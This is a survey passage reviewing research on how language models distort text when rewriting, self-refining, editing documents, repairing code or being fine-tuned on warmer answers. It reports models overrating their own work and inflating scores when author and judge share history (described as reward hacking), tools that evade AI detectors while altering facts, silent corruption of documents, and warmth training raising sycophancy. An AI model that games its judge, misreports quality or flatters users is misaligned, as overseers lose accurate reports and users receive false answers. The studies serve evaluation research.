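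Reading the edits shows that the argument itself changed. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, told to correct grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also deleted "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the comparison, so the reason given now counts against the conclusion.

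Abdulhai and colleagues report that models often changed a conclusion in this way, but they support this with examples rather than a count. The expert's feedback also makes the grammar test harder to interpret, because some of it concerned the essay's claims and evidence, and a model may have been trying to follow it. But the feedback can't account for every change, since the changes in emotional language were larger without it.

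In an experiment by the same researchers, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a model. Those who had the model write much of the text produced neutral essays 69% more often than people without access. They also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result, so a satisfaction score would not have shown the loss. Participants chose how much to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

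Asking a model to strengthen an argument can also improve one quality of the text and worsen another. In *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025), several older models rewrote argumentative texts to improve them. Scores for persuasiveness and coherence rose, but the larger models made the texts harder to read. The English texts became more negative in tone, while a set of short German texts became more positive.

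### Numbers, names and quotations

Some changes of meaning are easy to check because a detail, such as a date, either survives the rewrite or doesn't. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) checked such details in the output of AI "humanizers", tools that rewrite machine-written text so that AI detectors classify it as human. Public leaderboards rank these tools by how often they evade detection and how close the rewrite's embedding is to the original's, so a rewrite that gets a date wrong can still score well on both.

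The audit covered 11 commercial tools. A program extracted the numbers, dates, names of people and organisations, and quoted passages from each original and looked for them in the rewrite. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any.

Most of the changes were to words in quotation marks. No tool kept more than four of the 15 quoted passages word for word. Only six of the passages were statements by named people. The rest were mostly sample phrases or rhetorical questions, which a writer can reword without making the text false. Excluding quotations, the tools altered a number or a name in 11% to 58% of the documents, and ten of the 11 tools did so in at least a fifth.

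An open model with 12 billion parameters did better on factual text from US government agencies. Its prompt required it to keep every fact, name, number and quotation unchanged, and it kept at least 97% of the numbers and names. However, its four versions reworded 12 to 14 of the 18 quoted passages, most of which were statements by named people. Rewording a person's statement is worse than rewording a sample phrase, because it attributes words to someone who never said them.

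The figures for individual tools are imprecise because each rests on only 20 documents. Only AI systems checked the program's accuracy, and one of them had also written the program. The program may overstate some changes, because it counts replacing "two decades" with "twenty years" as an alteration. It also doesn't detect the loss of a hedge such as "nearly", so it would miss most distortions of certainty.

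Tools that evaded detectors more often tended to keep fewer details (correlation −0.46), but with so few tools and documents this could be chance. Two tools that rarely evaded the detectors still altered details in 55% and 45% of documents. Evasion therefore doesn't seem to require altering facts. A tool that kept more of them would not rank higher on leaderboards that don't measure factual accuracy.

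### Additions that nobody asked for

Rewriting a text can also add opinions its author didn't express. In 2019 the French government collected hundreds of thousands of comments through the website of a national consultation, the Grand Débat National. For *The GDN-CC Dataset*, Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026) split such comments into single points and had four models, including GPT-4.1, rewrite each point clearly to make the comments easier to analyse. Five political science specialists then corrected the results.

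The researchers examined 100 of the rewrites that had needed correction. In 72% of the errors, the model had added analysis or a conclusion that the citizen had not expressed, despite instructions to add nothing. The other errors were awkward or padded phrasing (13%), misunderstanding or omission (12%) and unnecessary detail (3%). On average, the points that needed correction were 143 characters long in the citizens' words, 178 in the models' and 120 after correction, so much of the specialists' work was deletion.

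In a consultation, an invented justification is more serious than a clumsy sentence because officials may mistake it for public opinion. It could also go unnoticed. Lequeu and colleagues found that clarified comments were easier to group by opinion, but a score for how well comments group wouldn't show whether citizens gave the reasons in them.

Training on the specialists' corrections reduced the problem. GPT-4.1 added analysis in 19% of its rewrites, while Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, did so in 2% after this training. Gemma's most common remaining fault, in 12% of rewrites, was misrepresenting the point, mostly by oversimplifying it.

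Edits for neutrality create a similar problem for Wikipedia's editors. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 the original versions of sentences that human editors had corrected for biased language. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors removed. But it also made many other changes, including to grammar and style, despite instructions to change as little as possible. The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it removed, and someone would have to check each addition.

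Crowdworkers who didn't know which version was which rated GPT-4's as more neutral than a Wikipedia editor's in 70% of cases and more fluent in 61%. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that the extra polish influenced the neutrality ratings, and Reber and colleagues' examples suggested a similar effect in reward models. In some cases, the crowdworkers may have preferred GPT-4's version because it applied the neutrality policy more thoroughly than the editor had. Their preference still doesn't show that Wikipedia should accept the edits, since fluent additions can be wrong.

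### Rewrites that mostly kept the facts

Not every study finds frequent changes of meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite single claims from scientific papers and told it not to change their factual content. Four researchers then judged whether 282 of the rewrites had the same meaning as the originals. In 81.8% of their 391 judgments, they said the meaning was the same.

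| Type of rewrite | Judgments that the meaning was the same |
|---|---|
| One decorative word added, such as "notably" | 90.0% |
| One cautious word added, such as "possibly" | 84.5% |
| More cautious tone | 78.1% |
| More convincing to reviewers | 74.5% |

These results conflict less with those of Belem and colleagues than they seem to. The judges had instructions to treat meaning as factual content and to ignore differences of tone. By that standard, changing "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms" leaves the meaning intact, but it would probably count as a change in a test of certainty distortion.

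The figures for cautious edits also understate how often such edits change facts. Before choosing which rewrites to check, Wu and colleagues excluded those that hedged a number or comparison, such as "roughly 30%" for "30%". These made up about a quarter of the rewrites in a more cautious tone. Two of the four types added only one word, so they are weak evidence about ordinary rewriting. Even so, judges reported a change of fact in about one in five judgments, with individual judges' rates ranging from 5% to 33% of the rewrites they saw.

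The study offers better evidence that routine polishing is often harmless. The researchers asked 11 models whether a table or figure supported each of a set of original and rewritten claims. Edits for grammar, fluency or academic style mostly had little effect on the verdicts. Abdulhai and colleagues found much larger changes from grammar edits, but their models edited whole essays, which leave more room to rewrite, and also had feedback to follow.

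Cautious edits made all 11 models slightly more likely to accept a claim that the evidence contradicted, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Part of this increase may be correct, because a hedged claim is harder to refute. Edits meant to convince reviewers could make models less likely to accept a claim. One model judged a claim supported in nine of ten attempts, but in none after an edit changed "excelled in Writing" to "attains peak performance on writing tasks". These edits changed how often models accepted claims, but usually not the final verdict, because most models had been nearly certain to begin with.

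### Giving up detail to be more reliable

A revision can also make a text more accurate by making it less informative. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes selective abstraction, a method that replaces uncertain claims with vaguer ones. Its example is a 2023 demonstration of Google's Bard chatbot, which wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Without "very first", the sentence would have been true and still useful, because the telescope has taken pictures of such planets.

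The method revises an answer as follows.

1. The model splits its answer into short claims, each with a single piece of information.
2. It gives every claim a confidence score.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less and less specific versions and scores those too.
4. The program keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, or drops the claim if none does.
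5. The model joins the remaining claims into a new answer.

In the dizziness example, this could turn "Your tablets are causing the dizziness" into "Blood pressure tablets can cause dizziness". Restoring "may" would also correct the sentence, and it would keep the link to this user's tablets.

To measure the cost, Goren and colleagues estimate how much information a claim contains from how many things it could be true of:

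I = 1 − log(number of things that fit the claim) ÷ log(number of things of that kind)

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Changing "London" to "England" keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none. The formula does not weight details by how useful they are to the reader, although a patient may care far more about a dose than about the year a drug was approved.

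The researchers tested five models on requests for biographies and on factual questions about other subjects. A fact-checking program checked whether Wikipedia supported each claim. Across a range of levels of detail, selective abstraction had 21% less error on average than deleting uncertain claims for the biographies, and 13% less for the other questions. It also did better than asking a model to revise its whole answer and remove or soften uncertain claims. With the same amount of information left, its error rate was about 11 percentage points lower on biographies and 4 points lower on the other questions.

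Some of the apparent gain may come from the fact-checker, which counts a claim as wrong if it finds no supporting evidence. A true but obscure detail can therefore count as an error, and removing it would look like an improvement.

Raising the threshold generally lowers the error rate further but leaves less information in the answer. A program that selected revisions only for factual accuracy would favour very vague answers, which is why Goren and colleagues report error and retained information together. When they asked people and language models which answers were more useful, both generally preferred the revised versions, though how strongly depended on the model that wrote them. The method's main weakness is its reliance on the model's own confidence. If a model has high confidence in a false claim, the claim stays in the answer with all its detail.

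## Repeated refinement and the loss of accuracy

Like selective abstraction, self-refinement relies on a model's judgement of its own text, because the model must find a mistake before correcting it. If it finds none, it often rewrites the text anyway. Repeated rounds therefore tend to make a text more fluent but not more accurate, and changes can build up. When models repeatedly paraphrased radiology sentences, for example, the sentences became more certain.

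### Early tests of self-correction

Self-Refine's models had seldom detected their own errors in mathematics. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined this weakness by having models revise their answers over several turns on reasoning tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in this work, revision without good outside feedback often brought no consistent improvement. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2023 paper as evidence that revision can make answers worse.

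Xu and colleagues suspected that models misjudge their own work. In their main test, six models translated sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, listed the errors in their translations, and revised them. A minor error cost one point and a major error five, so scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25. The program kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the version before. The researchers then measured self-bias, the average amount by which a model overrates its own work:

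self-bias = average of (model's own score − true score)

The true score mostly came from an automatic comparison with a reference translation. A graduate student also scored samples of three models' translations from Yoruba, before and after ten rounds of refinement. Measured against the student's scores, GPT-4's self-bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9, while the translations showed no measurable improvement. Automatic ratings of fluency and understandability, however, rose for all three models.

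GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence meaning that a team now has four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. Its first translation described "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". This named the wrong animal, gave the age in months as the number of animals, and reversed the medical result. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then to "elaborated", but kept all three mistakes. The score it gave its own translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 at both the start and the end.

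The rule for accepting revisions probably contributed to the inflation, because it also accepted revisions that the model had merely overrated. Open models also overrated their work more when they used their own ratings to pick the best of several translations, without revising any. Llama 2 7B's self-bias rose from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

Accurate feedback led to real improvement. Xu and colleagues got this feedback from a separate model that could see the reference translation. It told GPT-4 the location, type and severity of each error, but not how to fix it. After two revisions of the same sentence, the translation described four-month-old mice that had recovered, and its human score was −1. This setup is a best case, because someone who needs a translation has no reference to check it against.

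### A judge that shares the writer's history

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found a similar inflation in a task with no single right answer. They took 23 college application essays written by people and had either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 act as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. Three people with a background in the humanities then scored each version using the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

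With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. The rubric had separate scores for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, and style. Human readers agreed with the judge that grammar and punctuation kept improving. On the other three qualities, they saw either no improvement after the first round or a decline towards the end.

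When a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so using a model as the judge does not by itself explain the gap. The gap was widest when author and judge were both given the previous three rounds, and it was no longer statistically significant when one was given more of the history than the other. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. If so, developers could avoid much of the inflation by having a judge score each version on its own. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but by less, and human readers thought its essays improved in later rounds.

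### Revising with and without a list of faults

RefineBench tests newer models on a wider range of work. Its 1,000 problems come from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, and each has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no requirements. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and an answer passes only if it meets every requirement. A model has five turns, one for its first answer and four for revision. In one condition, it revises without feedback and may stop if it finds nothing more to improve. In another, it receives feedback after each turn on which requirements its answer failed. The table shows pass rates for seven of the 34 models.

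| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unaided | Fifth turn, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| o3-mini | 19.5% | 18.7% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

For the 11 proprietary reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, unaided revision changed the pass rate by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. Most of the other models' pass rates fell slightly. Results were better in some fields, such as law, where unaided revision raised Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.0.

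The high scores with feedback are partly due to the test's design, because the feedback and the grade come from the same checklist. Even so, the larger models could usually correct a fault once they knew about it, but often could not find it themselves. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the checklist as criteria and otherwise revised alone, it passed 75.8% of problems after five turns, compared with 31.3% without it. When models received feedback on only half of the requirements, they dealt with those and continued to struggle with the rest.

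A stable pass rate can also hide losses. DeepSeek-R1's pass rate was 8.5% after the second turn and 8.6% after the third, but Lee and colleagues report that 19.1% of its results went from right to wrong between those turns, and only 8.1% went from wrong to right. These shares are too large to refer to complete passes, so they presumably count individual requirements.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation for such results. They argue that a model's first answer contains no information about the truth that wasn't already in the question, so rereading it cannot reduce the model's uncertainty. To test this, they had people and models answer questions, then review their answers and change them if they wished.

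On multiple-choice mathematics, revising was no better than answering from scratch for any of the five main models, and it was slightly worse for one. In another task, the models guessed a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review, and revision made all five less accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean squared error, for example, rose from 1.59 to 2.06. Tao and colleagues report that newer models, including GPT-5.2, also failed to improve reliably.

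People did improve, although they had no new information either. Their average error on the film ratings fell from 2.43 to 2.00. The best three people also improved, from 1.60 to 1.21, so a poor start doesn't explain the gain. A second look can evidently help someone make better use of what is already in the question. A lack of new information therefore doesn't rule out successful self-correction by models, even though these models rarely succeeded.

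### More fluent translations

Xu and colleagues found that fluency improves more readily than accuracy, and a much larger study with newer models found the same. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine models translate literary texts in seven language pairs and revise them up to four times. The most reliable method was to translate a long passage at once, then revise it about a sentence at a time with a simple request for a better version. Professional translators marked the errors in translations by four of the models. The table shows how revision with the simple request changed those translations' scores, out of 100.

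| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |

The overall score counts errors of every kind, weighted by severity, and is not the average of the other columns. It rose for all four models, although accuracy fell for three. The drops were small, and the smallest could be due to chance. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that became more accurate, started with by far the least accurate translations and so had the most errors to fix.

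Revision did better in a second test, in which translators compared DeepSeek-V3's first and revised versions of passages of 200 to 300 words, translated from English into German and Spanish. On accuracy, they preferred the revision in 50% of cases and the first version in 16%, and rated the rest as ties. The preference came mostly from Spanish, where they chose the revision in 37 of the 40 comparisons that were not ties, compared with 14 of 27 in German. On fluency, they preferred the revision in 76% of cases and the first version in 2%. The smoother wording may have influenced their judgments of accuracy, or the revisions may really have been more accurate in Spanish.

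The instruction also affects which quality improves. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to focus on accuracy raised accuracy by 1.0 point and the overall score by 2.3, according to an automatic judge. The simple request lowered accuracy by 0.2 points but raised the overall score by 3.6, so a developer comparing the two instructions by overall score would choose the one that didn't improve accuracy. When DeepSeek-V3 revised its translations without seeing the original text, fluency still rose by 2.0 points, but accuracy fell by 3.8.

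To find out how models decide what to change, Tan and colleagues checked whether DeepSeek-V3 revised the words it had been least sure of, as a careful corrector might. It did not. The model's confidence in a word predicted whether it would change that word no better than a coin toss. The researchers then compared two scores for each translation y of a source text x, both computed from the probabilities that DeepSeek-V3 assigns to words:

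s(y) = log p(y) ÷ length of y

s(y | x) = log p(y | x) ÷ length of y

The first score measures how natural the translation is to the model as a piece of text, and the second measures how likely it is as a translation of the source. After four rounds, the first had risen by 0.057 and the second had fallen by 0.175. Tan and colleagues conclude that revision moves a text towards the model's typical way of writing and does not mainly repair errors. The rise in the first score supports this. The fall in the second is weaker evidence, because the model wrote the first draft by choosing the most likely next word given the source, and almost any change to such a draft would lower the second score.

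If revision pulls a text towards the reviser's own writing, a weaker model should make a stronger model's draft worse. When Qwen2.5-14B, the weaker model, revised DeepSeek-V3's translations, the automatic judge's overall score fell from 85.7 to 75.9 in one round. When DeepSeek-V3 revised Qwen2.5-14B's translations, the score rose from 64.8 to 83.1.

### Documents that lose content under editing

Users also ask models to reorganise or convert documents, usually expecting the content to stay the same. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of the content survives. The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting, crystallography, music notation and fiction. Each document comes with pairs of instructions that undo each other, so the researchers can check the result without writing a correct answer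 for every edit. A test runs as follows.

1. The model receives the document and an instruction. For an accounting ledger, this might be to split the entries into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, the same model receives the result and the reverse instruction, which is to merge the files into one ledger in date order.
3. A program extracts the contents of the original and the restored document and compares them. In a recipe, for example, it treats 0.2 kg of butter as equal to 200 g but counts 800 g as an error.
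4. The restored document becomes the starting point for another round trip, usually with different instructions. Ten round trips make 20 interactions.

The score after k interactions is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document, ŝ is the version restored after k/2 round trips, and sim is their similarity. Perfect editing would keep the score at 100%. So would leaving the document alone, so Laban and colleagues checked that the models really attempted the edits. The table shows average scores for six of the 19 models.

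| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

After 20 interactions, the best three models had corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. A short test would have been a poor guide to these longer-run results, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20.

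Most of the damage came from a few large failures, although the averages make the decline look gradual. Round trips in which a document lost at least 10 points accounted for over 80% of the total loss in every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such failure in 62% of its runs. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones more often kept it but introduced errors, which a user could easily overlook.

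Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models still scoring at least 98% after 20 interactions. Laban and colleagues consider a model that scores this high ready for such work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on code and highly structured documents than on ordinary prose. Scores were also lower on longer documents. GPT-5.4 ended at 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000.

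Four GPT models all did worse when the researchers gave them basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The drop was 6 points on average and 3 for GPT-5.4. A model that can run code could alter one line without copying out the rest, but these models often still wrote out whole files, and using the tools gave them much more text to process. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* cautions that this was a simplified set-up, and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools.

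DELEGATE-52 measures how well models preserve a document's content while editing it. The results show how much a document can lose when a model is only trying to follow instructions. A score that rated only the requested change would not reflect that loss. The researchers did not measure user satisfaction or use a score to select or reward edits, so the results do not show a model giving up accuracy to raise a total score.

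The newest model in the experiment, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026. The stronger models released since may well do better, given that GPT-5.4 came only 16 months after the version of GPT-4o that ended at 14.7%.

### Repairs that break security checks

Python's good result does not extend to every kind of code. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied infrastructure code, which sets up cloud services such as storage and user permissions. Two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, wrote the code and repaired it up to five times. Before each repair, validation programs reported errors, including failed security checks, such as a check that stored data was encrypted. In 24.8% of repairs, the code failed at least one security check that it had passed before.

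That figure depends heavily on how regressions are counted. One check can apply to several parts of a system, passing for some and failing for others. The 24.8% includes every step in which a check passed anywhere before the repair and failed anywhere after it, even if nothing had changed. Under a stricter count, which includes only checks that passed everywhere before and failed everywhere after, 5.2% of steps have regressions. Agyekum and Santos conclude that most of the apparent regressions are measurement artefacts. But the strict count can miss real damage. If a repair removes the encryption from one of two storage areas, the check still passes for the other, so the loss isn't counted. The true rate probably lies between the two figures.

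Later repairs undid some of the damage. By the broader count, 36.6% of the broken checks passed again later in the same run, usually after the next repair. By the stricter count, 44.0% did. Steps with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 in other steps. Most often, the model had added, removed or renamed whole components and lost security settings in the process.

Earlier studies of repeated code repair reported the best result so far at each step, which cannot fall. The actual pass rate rose from 73.2% to 83.4% after four repairs, then fell to 82.6% after the fifth. These averages cover different sets of programs, because a run ended once its code passed every check. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three repairs, when the rate was 83.1%. Keeping the version with the highest pass rate would also avoid a late decline, but that version could still fail a check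 that an earlier one had passed.

### Revision with exact feedback

The model broke things that had worked in these repairs, even though the feedback came from outside the model. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested how well models revise when the feedback is correct and complete, using requirements that a program can check with certainty. Some tasks required the model to keep certain phrases and reach an exact word count, some required particular words in particular places, and others set the number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited sentence length. After every revision, the program reported all remaining violations. A model succeeded if it met every requirement at once within eight revisions.

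The best models almost always succeeded, with GPT-5.6 Sol averaging 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 averaging 99.0%. Qwen3 32B averaged only 56.0%, and Qwen3 1.7B, the weakest of the 19 models, averaged 17.4%. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, well above the larger Qwen3 32B, so size alone did not determine success. Better first drafts did not explain Llama's lead either, because when it and three other small models revised identical drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded 43 to 77 percentage points more often than the others.

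Some models hardly responded to the feedback. For example, Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when the program asked for up to 20 more words or up to 10 fewer. In failed runs, models also tended to repeat an earlier version word for word, after which they were much less likely to succeed. Removing the earlier conversation changed how often models stopped repeating earlier versions, but it did not reliably raise their final success rate.

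These results support the findings from RefineBench and from Xu and colleagues that specific, accurate feedback can make revision work if the model can act on it. The strongest models now seem able to do so when the feedback concerns length and wording. Factual accuracy is harder to secure this way, because a paragraph can meet every length and wording requirement and still be false. In the dizziness example, a program could check whether a revision still contained the word "may", but not whether the tablets were causing the dizziness.

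## Training a model on revised answers

A faulty revision misleads whoever reads it. If developers train a model on faulty revisions, the model can repeat the fault when it answers questions that appeared nowhere in the training data. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, which makes each word of the example answers more likely. For a question x and an example answer with words y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces

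L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

The formula treats every word alike, so the model learns from accidental changes as well as intended ones. A slip in one answer has little effect, but if an editing model makes the same kind of change in thousands of answers, the fine-tuned model can lower L by learning that pattern. For example, the stock refusals in Kim and Kim's training answers made a model turn down harmless requests. Someone who checks the edited answers one at a time may see nothing wrong, because each change is small.

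Training a model on a new style can also change its other behaviour. If friendly people in the model's earlier training text tended to avoid contradicting others, training it to sound friendly may make it less likely to contradict a user, even if every revised answer is accurate.

### Warmer answers and more errors

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier tone affects accuracy. They drew 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 answers, from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. They balanced the sample across types of request, such as factual questions, advice and creative writing. GPT-4o rewrote every answer to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve its exact meaning, content and factual accuracy. The researchers compared a random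 sample of 50 rewritten answers with the originals.

They then fine-tuned five models on the warm answers: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. They measured warmth with a program that calculated how much more likely a text was after an opening such as "My friend said" than after one such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the versions from the end of the second pass. Human raters also found these versions warmer than the original models.

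The models answered questions from four tests in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The table shows the average rise in error rate across the five models.

| Test | Subject | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical questions | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| MASK (disinformation) | Requests to promote conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

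After adjustment for differences between models and tests, the error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The original models had made errors in 4% to 35% of cases, so this was a relative increase of about 60%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions, since all four averages in the table are below 9.

The researchers also added a personal remark to each question, such as one about the user's mood or the stakes. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 points when they expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

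In another test, users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. This increased errors in both versions of each model, but the warm versions' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was about 7 points when users stated no false belief, so roughly 4 of the 11 points come from greater sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. When users expressed an emotion as well as a false belief, the gap was 12.1 points.

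Standard tests gave little sign of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who relied on these tests would have had no reason to hold back the other four models.

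### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the tone of its training answers. To check whether this explained the warm models' errors, Ibrahim and colleagues had the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and trained Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models also made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of test conditions. So for these three models, further training and the choice of conversations do not by themselves explain the warm models' loss of accuracy.

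The comparison is less controlled for GPT-4o than for the other two models. Training on cold answers made GPT-4o unstable, so the researchers lowered its learning rate, which meant that each training step changed the cold version less than the warm one. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) ran the cold control without GPT-4o and found a significant difference in about 90% of conditions, so the contrast was probably weaker in GPT-4o. The researchers also acknowledge that cold and warm answers may differ in more than warmth.

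The length of the warm models' answers explains very little of the increase in errors. Their answers averaged 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter answers were more often wrong. But each 100 characters made a difference of only 0.32 points, so the 143-character gap accounts for less than half a point. After adjusting for length, warm training still raised errors by 6.99 points.

The researchers also tried asking for warmth without any training, by putting the warmth instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Accuracy again tended to fall, though by less and not in every model and test. The largest losses, 14 points for Qwen2.5 32B and 12 for Llama 3.1 70B, came when users stated false beliefs. This method used no rewritten answers, so errors introduced by GPT-4o's rewriting cannot explain these losses.

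Such errors could still have added to the larger losses after fine-tuning. Even if all 50 checked rewrites were faithful, a sample that small cannot rule out faults in up to about 6% of the full set, or roughly 200 answers. Changes in certainty could be much more common, since Belem and colleagues found them in about 40% of rewrites despite instructions to avoid them.

### Possible causes and limits

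Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two causes but tested neither. First, models may learn from human conversation that warmth and candour conflict, because people often soften the truth to be kind. Second, human raters may reward warmth over correctness, as some evidence on preference labels suggests, and fine-tuning for warmth may amplify what the model learned from their ratings. The second cause is in dispute. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that the signals in preference data are mixed and largely appropriate, and attributes the pressure towards sycophancy during training to how developers specify the judge's rubric.

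The tests may overstate the risk to ordinary users if few people combine a factual question, an emotional disclosure and a false belief in one message. Companies may also use more elaborate training that avoids the problem. But companion apps may train on far more intimate conversations, which could make the effect larger. Ibrahim and colleagues tested mainly questions with a clear right answer, and they do not claim that every way of making a model warmer has the same drawback. All five models date from 2024, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

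### A challenge to the warmth result

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the training conversations caused most of the decline. They built a larger ShareGPT dataset of 15,870 conversations and made three versions of it. One kept the original answers, one made every answer warm, and one varied the tone by subject. They trained three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on each version. The table shows average accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used.

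| Model | Before training | Original answers | Warm answers | Varied tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 62% | 60% | 63% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67% | 62% | 61% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 63% | 54% | 58% | 55% |

Training on the original answers lowered accuracy about as much as training on warm ones, and it lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy more. Shi and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the test. ShareGPT consists of long conversations, while the tests use single questions. A fall in accuracy after warm fine-tuning therefore doesn't by itself show that warmth caused it.

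But this doesn't explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models held up after training on ShareGPT conversations. Model size may be part of the reason. The smallest model in the cold control had 32 billion parameters, and the only warm model to lose general knowledge in the earlier study was the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Shi and colleagues' dataset also had almost ten times as many conversations, so training on it could change a model more.

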